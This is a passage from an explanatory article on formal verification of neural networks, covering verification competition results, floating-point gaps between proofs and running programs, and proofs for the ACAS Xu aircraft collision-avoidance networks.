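Regions that correspond to physical changes can be just as small. One set of problems in the competition concerns indoor robots whose cameras move by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Three tools settled 99 of these 100 problems, but a robot moving at one metre per second travels more than three centimetres between frames if its camera records 30 frames per second.

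Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually reduces accuracy. Kaulen supplied the competition with networks of this kind, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. One of them classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct under every change of up to 2/255 per colour value. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The second network's guarantees cover larger changes, but it misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered test images.

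### Conditions that nobody can write down

Carmakers worry more about a network missing a pedestrian in fog than about errors caused by pixel changes of 1/255. Proving that the network never misses one would require a formula that picks out exactly the images of pedestrians in fog. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is the oracle problem again.

A formula can describe part of the condition. For example, an engineer could imitate fog by mixing each pixel of a photograph with grey,

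new pixel = (1 − t) · old pixel + t · grey,

and ask a verifier to cover every t from 0 to 0.5. This property has only one varying input, so it may be fairly easy to settle. But it covers one pedestrian in one photograph, under fog that is equally thick everywhere, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

A more flexible approach uses a second network to define the condition. In one set of competition problems, a generative network redraws an image of a handwritten digit at a slant set by a few numbers, and a classifier labels the result. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks every setting of those numbers within a range. Six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another set uses a network that draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead, where five numbers control the surroundings and the distance to the vehicle. α,β-CROWN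 settled 20 of these 21 problems, although some of the networks have tens of millions of parameters.

These proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen range. If it can't produce a vehicle half hidden by spray, the proofs don't cover that case. The generator may also produce images that would never occur in reality, so a counterexample isn't always a failure on a valid input. A proof about real roads would require showing that the generator can produce every image a camera might record, and that set of images has no formal definition either.

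Text has a similar problem. For the sentence classifiers in the table, another network first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of one sentence. Most points in the box probably don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

### The network in the proof and the program that runs

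Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they have to round. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. On a machine that keeps three digits, 1000 + 1 rounds to 1000, so 1000 + 1 − 1000 gives 0, while 1000 − 1000 + 1 gives 1. A network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the software and how many inputs the network handles at once.

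*Reluplex* used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz's team acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding errors didn't guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Even if the verifier handles its own rounding correctly, its proof applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, while the program that runs also rounds and so computes a slightly different function.

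Szász and his co-authors showed that this gap can matter. They altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or order of its calculations. Some versions were about 98% accurate on one system and almost always wrong on another. They tested eight verifiers on these networks, and each missed at least two of the planted behaviours.

If nobody has tampered with a network, rounding errors are usually tiny and would change a label only where two scores are almost equal. A developer could guard against this by proving that the right class wins by a clear margin. The gap is more serious for someone verifying a network from an untrusted source. Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the system that runs the network. For example, if the precision, rounding and order of the calculations are fixed and known, a verifier can get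 a sound result by calculating bounds in exactly the same way.

Rounding also affects the competition. Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. They now count a counterexample as proof that another tool is wrong only if it breaks the property without any tolerance when they run the network with a fixed version of the software.

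### Proofs over wide regions

The best evidence that proofs can cover more than tiny regions comes from aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS Xu is a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The output is either "no conflict" or advice to turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

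Because there are so few inputs and each has a physical meaning, engineers can write properties that cover whole classes of encounters. One property is that a particular network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height. It covers every distance up to 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km), every direction and heading, and nearly the full range of speeds. If a verifier proves such a property, no encounter in that range can break it, however rare. By contrast, an earlier test of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every test had passed, a failure rate of two in a million would still have been possible under the rule of three.

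Verifiers have become much faster on these networks, partly because hardware has improved. In 2017, Reluplex ran out of time on the strong-turn property and took 50 hours to prove another property. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, taking at most 116 seconds on each combination. Verifiers do similarly well on other control problems with few inputs. In one set of 12 problems, the task is to determine whether a safety condition holds in every state of a simple controlled system, described by two to six numbers. Three tools settled all 12, proving that the condition holds in six and finding counterexamples in the other six.

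Engineers still have to decide whether they chose the right property. Reluplex found that 35 of the collision-avoidance networks broke a rule against rating "no conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The developers accepted this because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

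Most of the proofs also concern a single piece of advice, while a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with a model of the aircraft's motion. They found situations in which an aircraft following the networks' advice would collide with the other aircraft.
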